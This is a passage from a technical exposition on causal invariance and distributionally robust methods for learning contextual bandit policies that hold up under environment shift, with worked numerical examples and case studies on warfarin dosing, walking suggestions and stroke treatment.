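The loss is easy to calculate in a variant of the earlier example with two observed variables. As before, X1 equals γ_e × U plus noise, and X2 is unrelated to U. Action 0 still earns X2 + U, but action 1 now earns −X2 − U, so X2 also affects which action is better. U, X2 and the noise in X1 are standard normal. Action 0 is better whenever X2 + U is positive, but the learner observes X2 and has to infer U from X1.

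A policy that uses X2 alone takes action 0 when X2 is positive. Because U averages zero whatever X2 is, this policy's average reward is the average absolute value of X2, √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, for any value of γ_e.

In a training environment with γ_e = 1, the best guess of U is X1/2. The best policy that uses both variables therefore takes action 0 when X2 + X1/2 is positive. Its expected reward in any of these environments is

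0.80 × (1 + c/2) / √(1 + v/4)

where c is the covariance of X1 and U, and v is the variance of X1. In training, c is 1 and v is 2.

| Environment | Policy using X2 alone | Policy using X1 and X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training (γ = 1) | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| X1 keeps its variance but has no link to U | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| The link reverses (γ = −1) | 0.80 | 0.33 |

The clue adds 0.18 per round in training, but subtracts 0.15 when the link disappears and 0.47 when the link reverses. In the environment without the link, the observed variables have the same distribution as in training, so a learner that sees only contexts cannot detect the change. The policy keeps using X1, which is now noise, and sometimes overrides a correct signal from X2.

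The clue is still worth using if the shifts are mild. By the same formula, the policy that uses both variables earns more than the policy that uses X2 alone whenever γ is above 0.25, and it earns at least 0.87 if γ always lies between 0.5 and 1. But if γ can take any value, its reward can get arbitrarily close to −0.80. For any γ below −2, it does worse than the zero earned by a policy that always takes the same action.

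### Invariant sets and invariant policies

A set S of observed variables is invariant if the reward has the same distribution given S in every environment, provided that the policy uses only the variables in S. A policy is invariant if it uses only the variables in some invariant set.

Saengkyongam and colleagues use a graph to state the condition. They add a node for the environment, with an arrow to every variable whose mechanism differs between environments. They also remove the arrows into the action from all context variables outside S. S is invariant if it d-separates the environment from the reward in this graph. This resembles the conditionally benign property that C-UCB needs, except that the reward's distribution must be the same across environments instead of across arms.

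In the example, {X2} is invariant, but any set that contains X1 is not. The empty set is invariant only if the distribution of X2 is the same in every environment. If the average of X2 rises from 0 to 1, the reward of the policy that uses only X2 rises from 0.80 to 1.17. An invariant policy's reward can therefore differ between environments, but the best action for each value of X2 stays the same.

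The idea comes from research on how to discover causes. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from a property that earlier work called autonomy or modularity. Given all its direct causes, a variable keeps the same distribution under any intervention that leaves its own mechanism unchanged. To find the causes of a target variable, their method tests every subset of the candidate variables for invariance across environments and keeps only the variables that all the accepted subsets share. If the test rejects a truly invariant set at most 5% of the time, then with at least 95% probability every variable that remains is a true cause.

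A policy needs relations that stay stable across environments, but they don't have to be causal. Suppose a lab test reflects a hidden gene that affects recovery. Changing the test result would not affect recovery. But if the gene affects the result in the same way in every hospital, and nothing that differs between hospitals influences the test, the result can belong to an invariant set. It then helps the policy choose a treatment in hospitals that were not in the training data.

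### When no other policy does better

Ignoring unstable clues makes a policy safer, but some other policy might use them in a clever way and have a higher robust value. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that this cannot happen under three conditions:

- At least one invariant set exists.
- Every hidden variable acts directly on the reward.
- For every environment in ℰ, there is an environment in ℰ with the same distribution of observed contexts in which the confounding is absent, so that the unstable variables have no link to the hidden ones.

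The invariant policy that does best in the training environments then has the highest robust value of all policies.

The proof begins with a single invariant set S. The expected reward of each action given S is the same in every environment, so the pooling argument applies as if S were the whole context. Among the policies that use only S, the one that is best in training is therefore best in every environment.

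There may be several invariant sets, and the best one in training might not be the best elsewhere. But if every hidden variable acts directly on the reward, one invariant set contains all the others. It consists of every context variable except the unstable ones. A variable is unstable if the environment changes it directly and it shares a hidden cause with the reward, or if it is affected by such a variable. A policy can ignore extra information, so the best policy on the largest invariant set, π*, is at least as good in every environment as any other invariant policy.

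It remains to compare π* with an arbitrary policy π. For any environment e, let f be the environment with the same contexts and no confounding. In f, the unstable variables contain no information about the reward beyond what the invariant ones already provide, so π cannot beat π* there. And π* earns the same in f as in e, because its expected reward depends only on the distribution of contexts. Therefore

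V_ℰ(π) ≤ value of π in f ≤ value of π* in f = value of π* in e

This is true for every e, including those where π* does worst, so V_ℰ(π) is at most V_ℰ(π*). In the example, f is the environment where X1 keeps its variance but has no link to U. No policy can earn more than 0.80 there, however it uses X1. The argument does not need an environment in which the link reverses.

The condition about absent confounding concerns environments the learner has not seen, so no test on the training data can confirm it. It holds if environments can change the affected variables arbitrarily. It fails if γ always stays between 0.5 and 1, and the invariant policy then has a robust value of 0.80 when 0.87 was possible. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, raise the same objection to invariant prediction.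 In their example, a program has to tell cows from camels in photographs. In one set, 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels on sand, and in another set both figures are 70%. An invariant predictor ignores the background because the background's relation to the animal varies, although it would be useful wherever both figures are above 50%.

The condition that hidden variables act directly on the reward rules out another kind of failure, in which the invariant set that works best in training is not the best one in a new environment. Saengkyongam and colleagues describe a graph with four observed variables in which some hidden variables affect only the context. The sets {X1, X4} and {X2, X3} are both invariant, but no set of three or more variables is. By symmetry, the first pair may be better in training and the second in a new environment, and we can't tell from the training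 data which will be better there.

The requirement that an invariant set exists is also more restrictive than it may seem. Their framework allows the environment to change the hidden variables as well as the observed ones. But if it changes a hidden variable that acts directly on the reward, there is a path

e → U → Y

that no observed variable can block, and no set is invariant. This would happen if a gene that affects the response to a drug were more common on one continent than on another and nobody recorded it. For the same multi-environment setting, *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* (2023) proposes a weaker form of invariance.

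A weaker guarantee requires only that an invariant set exists. In every environment, the best invariant policy then earns at least as much as any policy that always takes the same action. For each value of the invariant variables, it takes the action that is best in every environment, so adapting to these variables never reduces what it earns. The policy that uses both variables lacks this guarantee, since it earns less than a fixed action when γ is below −2.

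### Testing invariance with another policy's data

The learner has to judge from the log whether a set is invariant, but the logging policy can make an invariant set look unstable. Suppose the log in the example covers two environments, one with γ = 1 and one with γ = −1. The logging policy took action 0 with probability 0.9 when X1 was positive and 0.1 when X1 was negative. This rule usually worked in the first environment, where the average reward was 0.45 at every value of X2. It usually failed in the second, where the average was −0.45. The set {X2} therefore looks unstable, but only because the logging policy used X1.

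To test {X2}, the learner needs data from a policy that does not use X1. One such policy is enough, because Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that if a set passes under one policy that uses only its variables, it passes under all such policies. They assume faithfulness, which means that a set is never invariant by coincidence, for example because two effects cancel exactly.

The learner cannot run the test policy, but it can imitate it by resampling the log. Thams, Saengkyongam and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Testing under Distributional Shifts*, give each round the weight

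r = (probability of the action under the test policy) / (probability under the logging policy)

They then draw a smaller sample of distinct rounds, favoring those with large weights, and apply an ordinary statistical test to it. Suppose the test policy always takes action 0. Rounds with action 1 get a weight of 0. A round with action 0 gets a weight of 1/0.9 ≈ 1.1 if X1 was positive and 1/0.1 = 10 if X1 was negative, which makes up for the rarity of such rounds. In the resampled data, the average reward at each value of X2 is X2 itself in both environments, so {X2} passes the test.

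Importance weighting, which Lattimore and colleagues use to estimate arms' rewards, would not be enough here. It works for averages over single rounds, but many tests depend on the whole sample, for instance on how the observations rank against one another.

Thams and colleagues prove that, as the log grows, the resampled test's false alarm rate approaches the rate the ordinary test would have on real data from the test policy. This result requires the weights to have finite variance, which they do if the logging policy gives every action at least some minimum probability. It also requires the resample to grow more slowly than √n, where n is the number of rounds in the log. If the resample grows faster, the test can end up rejecting a true hypothesis almost every time.

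This limit could make the resample small, because √n is only 100 for a log of 10,000 rounds. But it only restricts how fast the resample grows with n, so it does not fix the size for a particular log. In many cases a larger resample also works, and Thams and colleagues provide a heuristic for choosing its size.

On the resampled data, the learner fits one model to predict the reward from S in all environments, then checks whether the prediction errors have the same distribution in each. The result can depend on the test policy. Suppose the two environments contribute equal amounts of data, and S is the set {X1, X2}, which is not invariant. If the test policy always takes action 0, the opposite links between X1 and U cancel out in the shared model. The errors then have exactly the same distribution in both environments, so the check doesn't detect that the set is not invariant. If the test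 policy takes action 0 when X1 is positive and action 1 when it is negative, the errors average 0.56 in one environment and −0.56 in the other.

Saengkyongam and colleagues therefore suggest using half of the data to search for the test policy that gives the strongest evidence against invariance, and the other half to run the test. They also describe an option that needs less computation, which is to run one test for each action with a policy that always takes it. In this example, this option would wrongly accept {X1, X2}.

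### From accepted sets to a policy

The complete algorithm combines these tests with ordinary policy learning:

1. For every subset S of the observed variables, resample the log to imitate a policy that uses only S, and test whether S is invariant across the training environments.
2. For every set that passes, use the full log to find the best policy that uses only S, and estimate its expected reward.
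3. Return the policy with the highest estimate, or no policy if no set passes.

In step 2, any method that learns policies from logged data will do. Saengkyongam and colleagues fit a function f(x_S, a) that predicts the reward of action a when the variables in S have the values x_S. They choose the f that minimizes the average of

(y − f(x_S, a))² / π_0(a | x)

where π_0(a | x) is the probability with which the logging policy chose the action. Each environment has equal weight in the average. The policy then takes the action with the highest predicted reward. Dividing by π_0 corrects for the logging policy's use of variables outside S. Suppose doctors gave a drug mostly to patients with good blood tests, and S leaves out the blood test. Without the correction, the drug would look better than it is.

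When there is little data, the policy learner can choose an unstable set, because a set passes whenever the test finds no evidence against it. The original method for finding causes does not share this weakness. Peters and colleagues keep only the variables that all accepted sets have in common, so a wrongly accepted set can only remove variables from their result, which makes it more cautious. The policy learner instead chooses the accepted set with the highest estimated reward, which is often an unstable set because it includes variables that are useful in training.

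For instance, if the training environments had γ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the learner would need a lot of data to reject {X1, X2}. The policy based on that set earns 0.98 in one environment and 0.96 in the other, so the learner would choose it over the policy that uses X2 alone. The guarantee for the resampled test covers only the opposite mistake of rejecting an invariant set.

### The cost of many variables

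With d observed variables, there are 2^d subsets to test. That is 1,024 subsets for ten variables and about a billion for thirty.

Saengkyongam and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the work. The learner can first discard variables that do not help predict the reward, for example with Lasso. It can also replace the full search with a greedy one, which starts from the empty set and adds or removes one variable at a time. At each step it moves to the accepted neighboring set with the highest expected reward. If the test rejects all the neighbors, it moves to the one with the weakest evidence against it. A greedy search can miss the best set because it does not test most of the subsets.

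Peters and colleagues also consider limiting the size of the set in their search for causes. With thirty variables and at most three in a set, only 4,526 subsets remain. Setting this limit requires knowing in advance that a small set is enough.

There is probably no efficient method for the general problem. Gu and colleagues study a simplified version in which the learner has data from two environments and uses only linear predictions. The learner must decide whether any set of variables has a best prediction formula that is nonzero and the same in both environments. They prove that this problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the number of variables unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

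The problem is hard even for a learner that knows the exact variances and covariances in both environments, so collecting more data does not help. It remains hard when the environments differ enough to determine the invariant set. The proof is about prediction, not policies, and it covers the worst case, so a search may still be fast on many real problems. Gu and colleagues also offer a method that needs less computation and finds the causal solution under additional conditions.

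### Why the training environments have to differ

If all the records come from one environment, there is nothing to compare, so every set of variables passes. The algorithm then chooses whichever variables work best in training, just as ordinary policy learning does. Similarly, Peters and colleagues prove that their method identifies no causes from a single environment, and that as environments are added, the set of causes it can identify grows or stays the same.

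To learn a policy for unseen environments, the learner must also assume that every set invariant across the training environments is invariant across all of ℰ. The assumption fails if something is the same in every training environment but changes later. For example, if γ equals 1 in every training hospital, {X1, X2} passes the invariance test no matter how many hospitals there are.

A test may accept the wrong variables even when the training environments clearly differ. Suppose γ is 0.5 in one environment and 2 in the other. The best guess of U from X1 is γ/(γ² + 1) × X1, which is 0.4 × X1 in both. For every policy that uses X1 and X2, the average reward given these variables is therefore the same in the two environments, and a test that compares only averages will accept the set {X1, X2}. The resulting policy earns 0.87 and 1.07 in training but only 0.42 in a new environment with γ = −1,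 where the policy using X2 alone would still earn 0.80. A test that compares whole distributions could detect the difference, because the variance of U that remains once X1 is known is 0.8 in the first environment and 0.2 in the second.

The number of environments a learner needs depends on how the environments differ. Peters and colleagues prove that in linear models without hidden variables, two environments can be enough to identify all the causes of a target if the noise in every other variable changes between them. If each environment changes only one variable, the ordinary environment plus one for each variable is enough. Some changes do not help identify the causes, such as an intervention on a variable unrelated to all the others.

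Invariant risk minimization, a related method that learns features for prediction instead of selecting variables, can need more environments. *Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) gives the number that its guarantee requires as more than

d − r + d/r

where d is the number of input dimensions and r the number that the learned features keep. With d = 10 and r = 5, this means at least eight environments, and they must not be too similar to one another.

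The analyst has some freedom in deciding what counts as an environment. Merging several hospitals into one gives each test more data, but it can hide the differences that would expose an unstable variable. Peters and colleagues warn against any division that depends on the outcome or on something the outcome affects. For example, grouping patients by how long they stayed in hospital after treatment could make even the true causes of recovery appear unstable.

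## Can robustness be had from weaker assumptions?

A policy based on an invariant set needs the reward to have the same distribution in every environment, given the variables in the set. This fails if one hospital has better nursing than another, so that all its patients recover more often. But to choose between two drugs, a doctor only needs to know which one works better for a given patient, and better nursing may help equally with both. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* develops this idea into a weaker condition. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) instead assumes a limit on how far the new environment can be from the old one and optimizes for the worst case within that limit, without looking for stable relations.

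### When only the difference between actions is stable

Take one action, say action 0, as a baseline. For a set S of observed variables, the effect of action a in environment e is

τ_e(x, a) = E_e[Y | X_S = x, action a] − E_e[Y | X_S = x, action 0]

The set S is effect-invariant if τ_e(x, a) is the same in every environment, for every x and a. The choice of baseline does not affect whether this holds. Equivalently, the expected reward is the sum of a part that does not depend on the environment and a part that does not depend on the action.

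In the paper's first example, the environment e is either 1 or −1, and every noise term is standard normal:

U = noise

X = e × U + noise

Y = 2e + X + U + A × (1 + X) + noise

The environment directly changes the reward and also changes what X reveals about the hidden variable U. The expected rewards for two values of X are as follows.

| | Action 0 | Action 1 | Effect of action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
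| X = 1, e = 1 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 2 |
| X = 1, e = −1 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| X = −2, e = 1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| X = −2, e = −1 | −3 | −4 | −1 |

The effect is always 1 + X, so action 1 is better whenever X is above −1. Following this rule earns an average of 3.20 in the first environment and −0.80 in the second, compared with 3 and −1 for always taking action 1. No set is invariant in the full sense here, so the algorithm from the last section would return no policy.

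The weaker condition can hold despite some hidden variables that break full invariance. If an unrecorded gene raises recovery by the same amount on every treatment, its frequency can differ between continents without changing any treatment's effect. But if the gene changes how well one drug works, that drug's average effect will usually differ between continents, so the weaker condition fails too.

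"The same amount" means the same absolute amount. Suppose two drugs cure 60% and 40% of patients in one hospital, and 30% and 20% in another. The first drug is better in both, but its advantage is 20 percentage points in the first hospital and 10 in the second, so the effect is not invariant. One could require only that the best action stay the same, but according to the paper, this is not enough for its guarantees.

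### A guarantee about gains

The learner's policy takes the action with the largest effect for each value of X_S. If several sets are effect-invariant, the learner compares their policies on a sample of contexts from the new environment, without needing rewards. This resolves the earlier case of two invariant pairs of variables, where the learner could not tell from the training data which pair would be better elsewhere.

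The first guarantee requires that every set that is effect-invariant in training remains so in the new environment. The policy's reward there is then at least as high as that of any policy that always takes the same action.

The second guarantee is about the worst case, which the paper measures by

inf over e of (value of π in e − value of always taking action 0 in e)

where e ranges over the environments with the same distribution of contexts as the new one. The policy has the highest possible worst-case gain if, in at least one of these environments, the variables outside the chosen set do not help to choose an action. The reason is the same as for full invariance.

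Measuring gains instead of rewards makes a difference. Take the last section's example with X1 and X2, and suppose that every reward is now 2 lower in the training environment and 2 higher in the environment where X1 has no link to U:

| Policy | Reward in training | Reward without the link | Worst gain over action 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X2 alone | −1.20 | 2.80 | 0.80 |
| X1 and X2 | −1.02 | 2.65 | 0.65 |

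The set {X2} is still effect-invariant, and its policy has the higher worst-case gain. But the other policy has the higher worst-case reward, because it does better in the environment where everyone does badly. So a hospital that wants to limit the worst outcomes in absolute terms can't rely on this guarantee.

### Testing for a stable effect

If the effects are linear, the learner can fit a regression that lets both the baseline reward and the effects differ between environments, then test whether the effects do differ. With suitable weights, this works even if the regression models the baseline poorly.

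For nonlinear effects, the learner calculates a noisy estimate of the effect for each round and tests whether its average depends on the environment, given X_S. Suppose a model predicts that 70% of patients recover with a drug and 50% without it, an effect of 0.2, and doctors gave the drug to half of them at random. A treated patient who recovers gets the value 0.2 + (1 − 0.7)/0.5 = 0.8, and one who does not gets 0.2 − 0.7/0.5 = −1.2. If 80% of treated patients actually recover, their values average 0.4. For untreated patients, the correction is subtracted instead of added, and their values average 0.2 if 50% recover, as predicted. The overall average is 0.3, which is the correct effect even though the model predicted 0.2.

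The paper evaluates both tests on simulated data with two training environments and 1,000 to 8,000 rounds. The test for nonlinear effects wrongly rejected the only effect-invariant set about 5% of the time, which was the intended error rate. The linear test did too, except when the effect was nonlinear. Both tests rejected the other sets more often with more data. In a sample from the example with e = 1 and e = −1, the p-value was 0.01 for full invariance and 0.64 for effect-invariance. Data from a mobile-health trial, discussed in the next section, showed a similar contrast.

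The learner can also use the unstable variables if it has a few rewards from the new environment. It then estimates the effects in that environment, constraining their average over the unstable variables to match the stable effects from training.

### Every distribution within a given distance

Blanchet, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits*, need neither a causal graph nor several environments. Their learner has a log from one environment, with distribution P_0, and looks for the policy that solves

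maximize over π: inf over P with D(P ‖ P_0) ≤ δ of E_P[Y(π)]

Here Y(π) is the reward under policy π. This is the robust value again, but the set of environments now contains every distribution within distance δ of the training data. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(P ‖ P_0) = E_P[log(P / P_0)]

which is 0 if the distributions are identical and grows as P makes outcomes common that were rare under P_0. P can differ from P_0 in the contexts, in how rewards depend on contexts and actions, or in both.

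Searching through all these distributions sounds impossible, but for a given policy the problem reduces to finding one number α:

worst-case value = maximum over α ≥ 0 of −α log E_0[exp(−Y(π)/α)] − αδ

The expectation uses only the training distribution, so the learner can estimate it from the log. The worst distribution multiplies the probability of each outcome by a factor proportional to exp(−Y/α), which makes low rewards more common. Finding the best policy is harder, and Blanchet and colleagues alternate between improving α and improving the policy, with no guarantee of reaching the optimum. If they do reach it, the policy's shortfall in worst-case value is of order 1/√n for n logged rounds, and they prove that no method has a better rate. This result requires bounded rewards, a known logging policy that gives every action some minimum probability, and no hidden variable that affected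 both the logged actions and the rewards.

When rewards are 0 or 1, the formula's worst-case value depends only on δ and the policy's success rate in training, and it rises with that rate. The robust policy is therefore the same as the ordinary one, but the estimate of its value is more pessimistic.

### Why a large set is a problem

The radius δ limits the size of a shift but not its kind. Suppose half the patients in the log are young and 60% recover. If the share of young patients rises to 72%, the KL divergence is about 0.1. It is also about 0.1 if the patients stay the same and the recovery rate falls to 38%. A hospital that chooses a radius large enough for the change in ages therefore also has to prepare for the fall in the recovery rate, even if it has good reason to rule that out.

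The effect on policies can be severe. In the example with X1 and X2, reversing the link between X1 and U gives an environment at a distance of exactly 2 from the training environment. Suppose there is also a third action with a certain reward of −0.5. For a radius of 2, the formula gives these worst cases:

| Policy | Training | Link reversed | Worst case within distance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X2 alone | 0.80 | 0.80 | −1.45 |
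| X1 and X2 | 0.98 | 0.33 | −0.85 |
| Always the third action | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

This measure ranks a guaranteed loss above a policy that earns 0.80 in both environments, because the set includes environments where even the reliable relation between X2 and the reward breaks down. At every radius, it also ranks the policy that relies on the unstable X1 above the one that ignores it. DRO with a single radius can therefore be overcautious and still favor a policy that relies on X1.

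Blanchet and colleagues suggest two ways to choose δ. The first is to measure the distances between earlier environments, such as cities, and assume that the new one will differ by a similar amount. The second is to decide how much value to give up for robustness. The learner calculates the best worst-case value for a range of radii and picks the largest radius at which the drop from the value at δ = 0 stays within that limit.

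### Other distances and separate limits

A KL set excludes reward values that never occurred in the log. The third action's reward was always −0.5 in the log, so every distribution in the set gives it that value, however large the radius. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (Shen, Xu and Zavlanos, 2023) uses the Wasserstein distance instead, which measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. A set based on this distance can include values that never occurred, and moving probability to a nearby value counts as a smaller change than moving it to a distant one. This approach usually requires more computation.

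One can also limit shifts in contexts and rewards separately. *Minimax Optimality for Factored Optimal-Transport Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (Luong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) does this by measuring the size of a shift with a user-defined function, so that a clinically serious change can count as larger than a harmless one. Its learner also penalizes the estimated reward of actions that are rare in the log. Earlier guarantees for separate limits needed enough data on every action in every context. The new guarantee still needs data on every context, but only on the actions that the best robust policy would take, and the paper proves that its rate is the best possible up to constants.

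If the policy can choose separately for each context, the limit on context shifts does not affect which policy Luong and colleagues' learner picks. This matches the pooling argument in the last section. The limit matters when a choice in one context restricts the choices in others, as in their test on the International Stroke Trial. The trial randomly assigned 19,435 patients to combinations of aspirin and heparin, and the policies could give heparin to at most 30% of patients on average across four patient groups. The researchers trained on most countries and tested on four others. They estimated that 43.36% of patients in the test countries would be alive and independent after six months under the robust policy, compared with 36.30% under the policy from the same learner with both radii set to zero.

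The 90% interval for this difference is 1.24 to 11.45 percentage points. It reflects variation between hospitals within the four test countries, but not the likely variation had other countries been used.

### Letting only some mechanisms move

Avery and colleagues use a causal model to rule out implausible shifts. Instead of limiting the total distance, they limit how much each uncertain mechanism can change and keep the others fixed. Their method works as follows:

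1. Draw the causal graph from background knowledge, if necessary with an algorithm that infers the last few arrows from data.
2. Split the data into groups, such as cities, and test for each variable whether its distribution given its direct causes differs between groups. Treat only the variables that fail this test as uncertain, along with any that experts consider uncertain.
3. For each uncertain variable, fit a linear equation in every group. If a coefficient is 0.05 in one city and 0.1 in another, let it vary between these values. Treat the intercept and the noise in the same way.
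4. Use an optimizer to find the values within these limits that give the lowest expected reward.
5. To learn a policy, find the best one under those worst-case values.

Step 5 works because, under their assumptions, the worst case is the same for every policy. In their example of LDL cholesterol and cardiovascular events, suppose a patient's LDL level L lies between 0 and 1, the risk of an event is β × L, and β is between 0.1 and 0.3. A drug halves L but has side effects as bad as an extra 0.03 risk of an event. Since L is never negative, β = 0.3 is the worst case whoever gets the drug. The drug then reduces the risk by 0.15 × L, so the robust policy treats everyone with a level above 0.2. If β is really 0.1, only patients above 0.6 benefit.

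The method can still be too cautious, because it assumes that all uncertain mechanisms can be at their worst at the same time.

Avery and colleagues compared the causal method with KL-based DRO, using either one radius or separate radii for contexts and rewards. They generated artificial data from a graph with nine context variables and three actions. They then measured how far each method's estimate of a policy's worst-case value was from the lowest value in 1,000 sampled data sets. The causal method had the smallest error throughout, and its advantage grew as the mechanisms became more uncertain.

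In policy learning, the KL method with separate radii failed to converge on these data. The KL method with one radius converged but gave more variable results than the causal method. After Avery and colleagues added a little noise to the data, neither KL method converged. These tests gave the causal method an advantage because the data came from linear equations like those it fits. When the reward was a sine function of the other variables, the causal method's policies became much worse.

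The other test used a real experiment on voter turnout in Michigan, with five cities for training and five for testing. The actions were to do nothing or to send one of four kinds of letter, and the reward was whether the person voted, minus a simulated cost. The causal method again estimated the worst-case value most accurately. But its policies were no better than those of the KL methods, and slightly worse at some sample sizes. Avery and colleagues conclude that the causal model was not needed to find a good policy for these data, and that errors in the model did some harm.

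Their claim that the method finds an optimal policy depends on the equations being accurate enough. Their strongest assumption, they say, is that the direct causes of every uncertain variable are known. A range that includes zero can allow for a doubtful arrow, but rewiring arrows at random made the estimates more erratic. For binary variables, the optimizer also replaces the usual S-shaped probability curve with three straight lines. At one point they work through, this gives a probability of 0.2 instead of the exact curve's 0.12.

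### What the learner must know in advance

The three approaches replace full invariance with different kinds of knowledge:

| Approach | Needed in advance | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Effect-invariance | Which variables make the effects of actions stable | The effects change in the new environment |
| DRO | How large the shift can be | The radius is too small, or so large that the policy is overcautious |
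| Causally constrained sets | Which mechanisms can change, and by how much | The graph or the equations are wrong |

In the example with X1 and X2, where only the link γ between X1 and U changes, whether a learner uses X1 depends on what it knows. A learner with data from environments that differ enough in γ can find out that X1 is unstable and ignore it. A learner that knows only a KL radius, and has only the first two actions, keeps using X1. One that knows γ will stay between 0.5 and 1 has good reason to use X1. But the method of Avery and colleagues would need measurements of U to fit the equations in this example, whereas the test for a stable effect works with U hidden.

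In practice, all three methods often draw this knowledge from differences between earlier environments. Suppose a reminder letter raised turnout by the same amount in every city on record. The test would find a stable effect, and a fitted equation would allow almost no variation in that effect. A radius based on the distances between these cities would reflect only their other differences. None of the three methods would then give a reason to expect a city where the letter lowers turnout.

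## Do causal policies cope better with real shifts?

The guarantees for invariant policies hold only if environments differ in certain ways, and only data can show whether real hospitals or patients do. Few studies have tested these policies on real data, and the two described below each had to simulate part of the decision problem. Prediction is easier to test because researchers can check predictions against recorded outcomes. On common benchmarks, the results of those tests have mostly been unfavorable to causal methods.

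### A simulation that meets the assumptions

Saengkyongam and colleagues first tested their method on artificial data similar to the earlier example, in which γ_e sets the link between X1 and the hidden variable U. Here the average of X2, α_e, also differs between environments. There are three actions, and action a earns

Y = b_a × X2 + c_a × U + noise

The numbers b_a and c_a are the same in every environment, and {X2} is the only invariant set. The researchers trained one policy on X2 alone and another on both variables, using 10,000 rounds from either two or six environments. They then measured each policy's regret relative to the best policy for each of many new environments.

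The worst regret of the policy based on X2 stayed below a fixed level, while that of the other policy did not. The difference could be large in environments far from the training ones. This is what the equations predict. Even a policy that knew U exactly could earn at most

E[max over a of c_a × U]

more per round than the best policy based on X2, and this number is the same in every environment. The policy that also uses X1 has no such limit. If γ_e and α_e are both large, a misleading X1 can outweigh X2, and the resulting mistakes cost an amount that grows with α_e.

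In this experiment the learner knew in advance which set was invariant. In a second experiment it had to test all four subsets, using a log from a policy that depended on both variables. There were 500 runs at each of five log sizes: 1,000, 3,000, 9,000, 27,000 and 81,000 total rounds. The test accepted {X2} at a high rate, above the intended 95% with fewer training environments. It accepted the other three sets less often as the log grew, and rejected them more often when the same number of rounds was spread over more environments.

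### Choosing a dose of warfarin

Warfarin is a blood thinner whose right dose varies from patient to patient. An international consortium collected data on about 5,700 patients, including each patient's right dose, from 21 research groups on four continents. Saengkyongam and colleagues turned these data into a bandit problem with three actions: a low, medium or high dose. The reward depends on the distance |D − m(a)| between the patient's right dose D and m(a), the median right dose in the chosen range. Their preprint gives this distance itself as the reward, which would make the worst dose the best choice. A minus sign is presumably missing, since higher rewards are better in the study and its logging policy favors doses close to a predicted optimum.

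The researchers simulated the logged decisions using records of real patients. A logging policy based on body mass index picked a dose for each patient, and the learner saw only the reward for that dose. Because the records included the right doses, the researchers could calculate the reward for any other policy. The data did not include the continents, so the researchers sorted the 21 research groups into four clusters by the racial makeup of their patients. They trained on three clusters and tested on the fourth, holding out each cluster in turn.

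To limit the search, they selected the ten features that best predicted the right dose: four demographic, four clinical and two genetic. They compared three methods:

- The first used all the features.
- The second tried every subset and kept the three with the highest estimated reward.
- The invariant method took the 20 subsets with the highest p-values in the invariance test, then kept the three of these with the highest estimated reward.

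The invariant method here is more lenient than the original algorithm because it always had 20 candidates, even if none was invariant.

All three methods did about equally well in every test cluster. Saengkyongam and colleagues suggest that the clusters may not have differed enough, and the design makes that plausible. The clusters were built to differ in racial makeup, but the policies could use each patient's race and two genetic factors. If the recorded features account for most of the difference between clusters, the pooling argument applies and invariance offers no further benefit. The result is compatible with the theory but is not evidence that invariance helps with real shifts.

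To create a harmful shift, the researchers removed the two genetic factors and added an artificial predictor, a weighted sum of those factors whose weights differed between clusters. The logging policy now used this predictor too. The invariant method then got more reward than the other two methods in most test clusters, and almost as much as a version that excluded the artificial predictor from the start. In one cluster it failed to exclude the predictor, possibly because the relation varied too little among the three training clusters for the test to detect the variation.

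The p-values were informative even without a cutoff, because among subsets that did about equally well in training, those with higher p-values tended to do better in the test cluster. But the artificial predictor had the very flaw the test is designed to detect. The experiment therefore shows that the method can find such a flaw among real patient features, but it does not show how often real predictors have it.

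### Sending walking suggestions

*Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* used data from HeartSteps V1, a 42-day trial in which 37 adults tried an app that encourages walking. Up to five times a day, the app randomized whether to suggest a short walk. The researchers kept the 27 users who had interacted with the app and treated each one as an environment, with an average of 160 decisions per user. The reward was the logarithm of the step count in the next 30 minutes. A policy could use four variables: time of day, location, how often the person used the app, and how much their step count around that time had varied over the past week.

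The invariance tests used real contexts, actions and rewards. No subset of the four variables passed the test for full invariance at the 5% level, which is unsurprising if some people simply walk more than others. Five subsets passed the test for a stable effect:

| Variables | p-value for a stable effect |
|---|---|
| Time of day | 0.61 |
| Time of day, step variation | 0.58 |
| Step variation | 0.53 |
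| Time of day, location | 0.09 |
| Time of day, location, step variation | 0.08 |

Every subset that included app use had a p-value close to zero, so app use seems to be an unreliable guide to how much a suggestion will help. This is the best evidence so far that the weaker condition can hold in real data where full invariance fails, although a high p-value can also mean that there was too little data to detect a difference.

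The test of the policies themselves was partly simulated, because the trial had ended and the researchers could not try a new policy on a new user. They left out one user at a time and learned a policy from the other 26. They then fitted a linear regression to the left-out user's data and used it to generate 1,000 decisions with their step counts.

The effect-invariant policy did slightly better on average than a policy that used all four variables, and better for 17 of the 27 users. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The study's p-value is much lower, at 0.008, because its test also accounts for the size of each difference, and the larger differences tended to favor the effect-invariant policy. That p-value treats the 27 comparisons as independent, although any two of the policies shared 25 training users. The simulation also drew each decision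 separately, so it could not show whether people tire of the suggestions.

### Causal features in prediction

Researchers have tested predictions on many more real shifts. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, trained about 42,000 models on 16 tasks, such as predicting diabetes, income, unemployment and death in hospital. Each task had data from several domains, which correspond to environments. In the diabetes task, the domains were racial groups.

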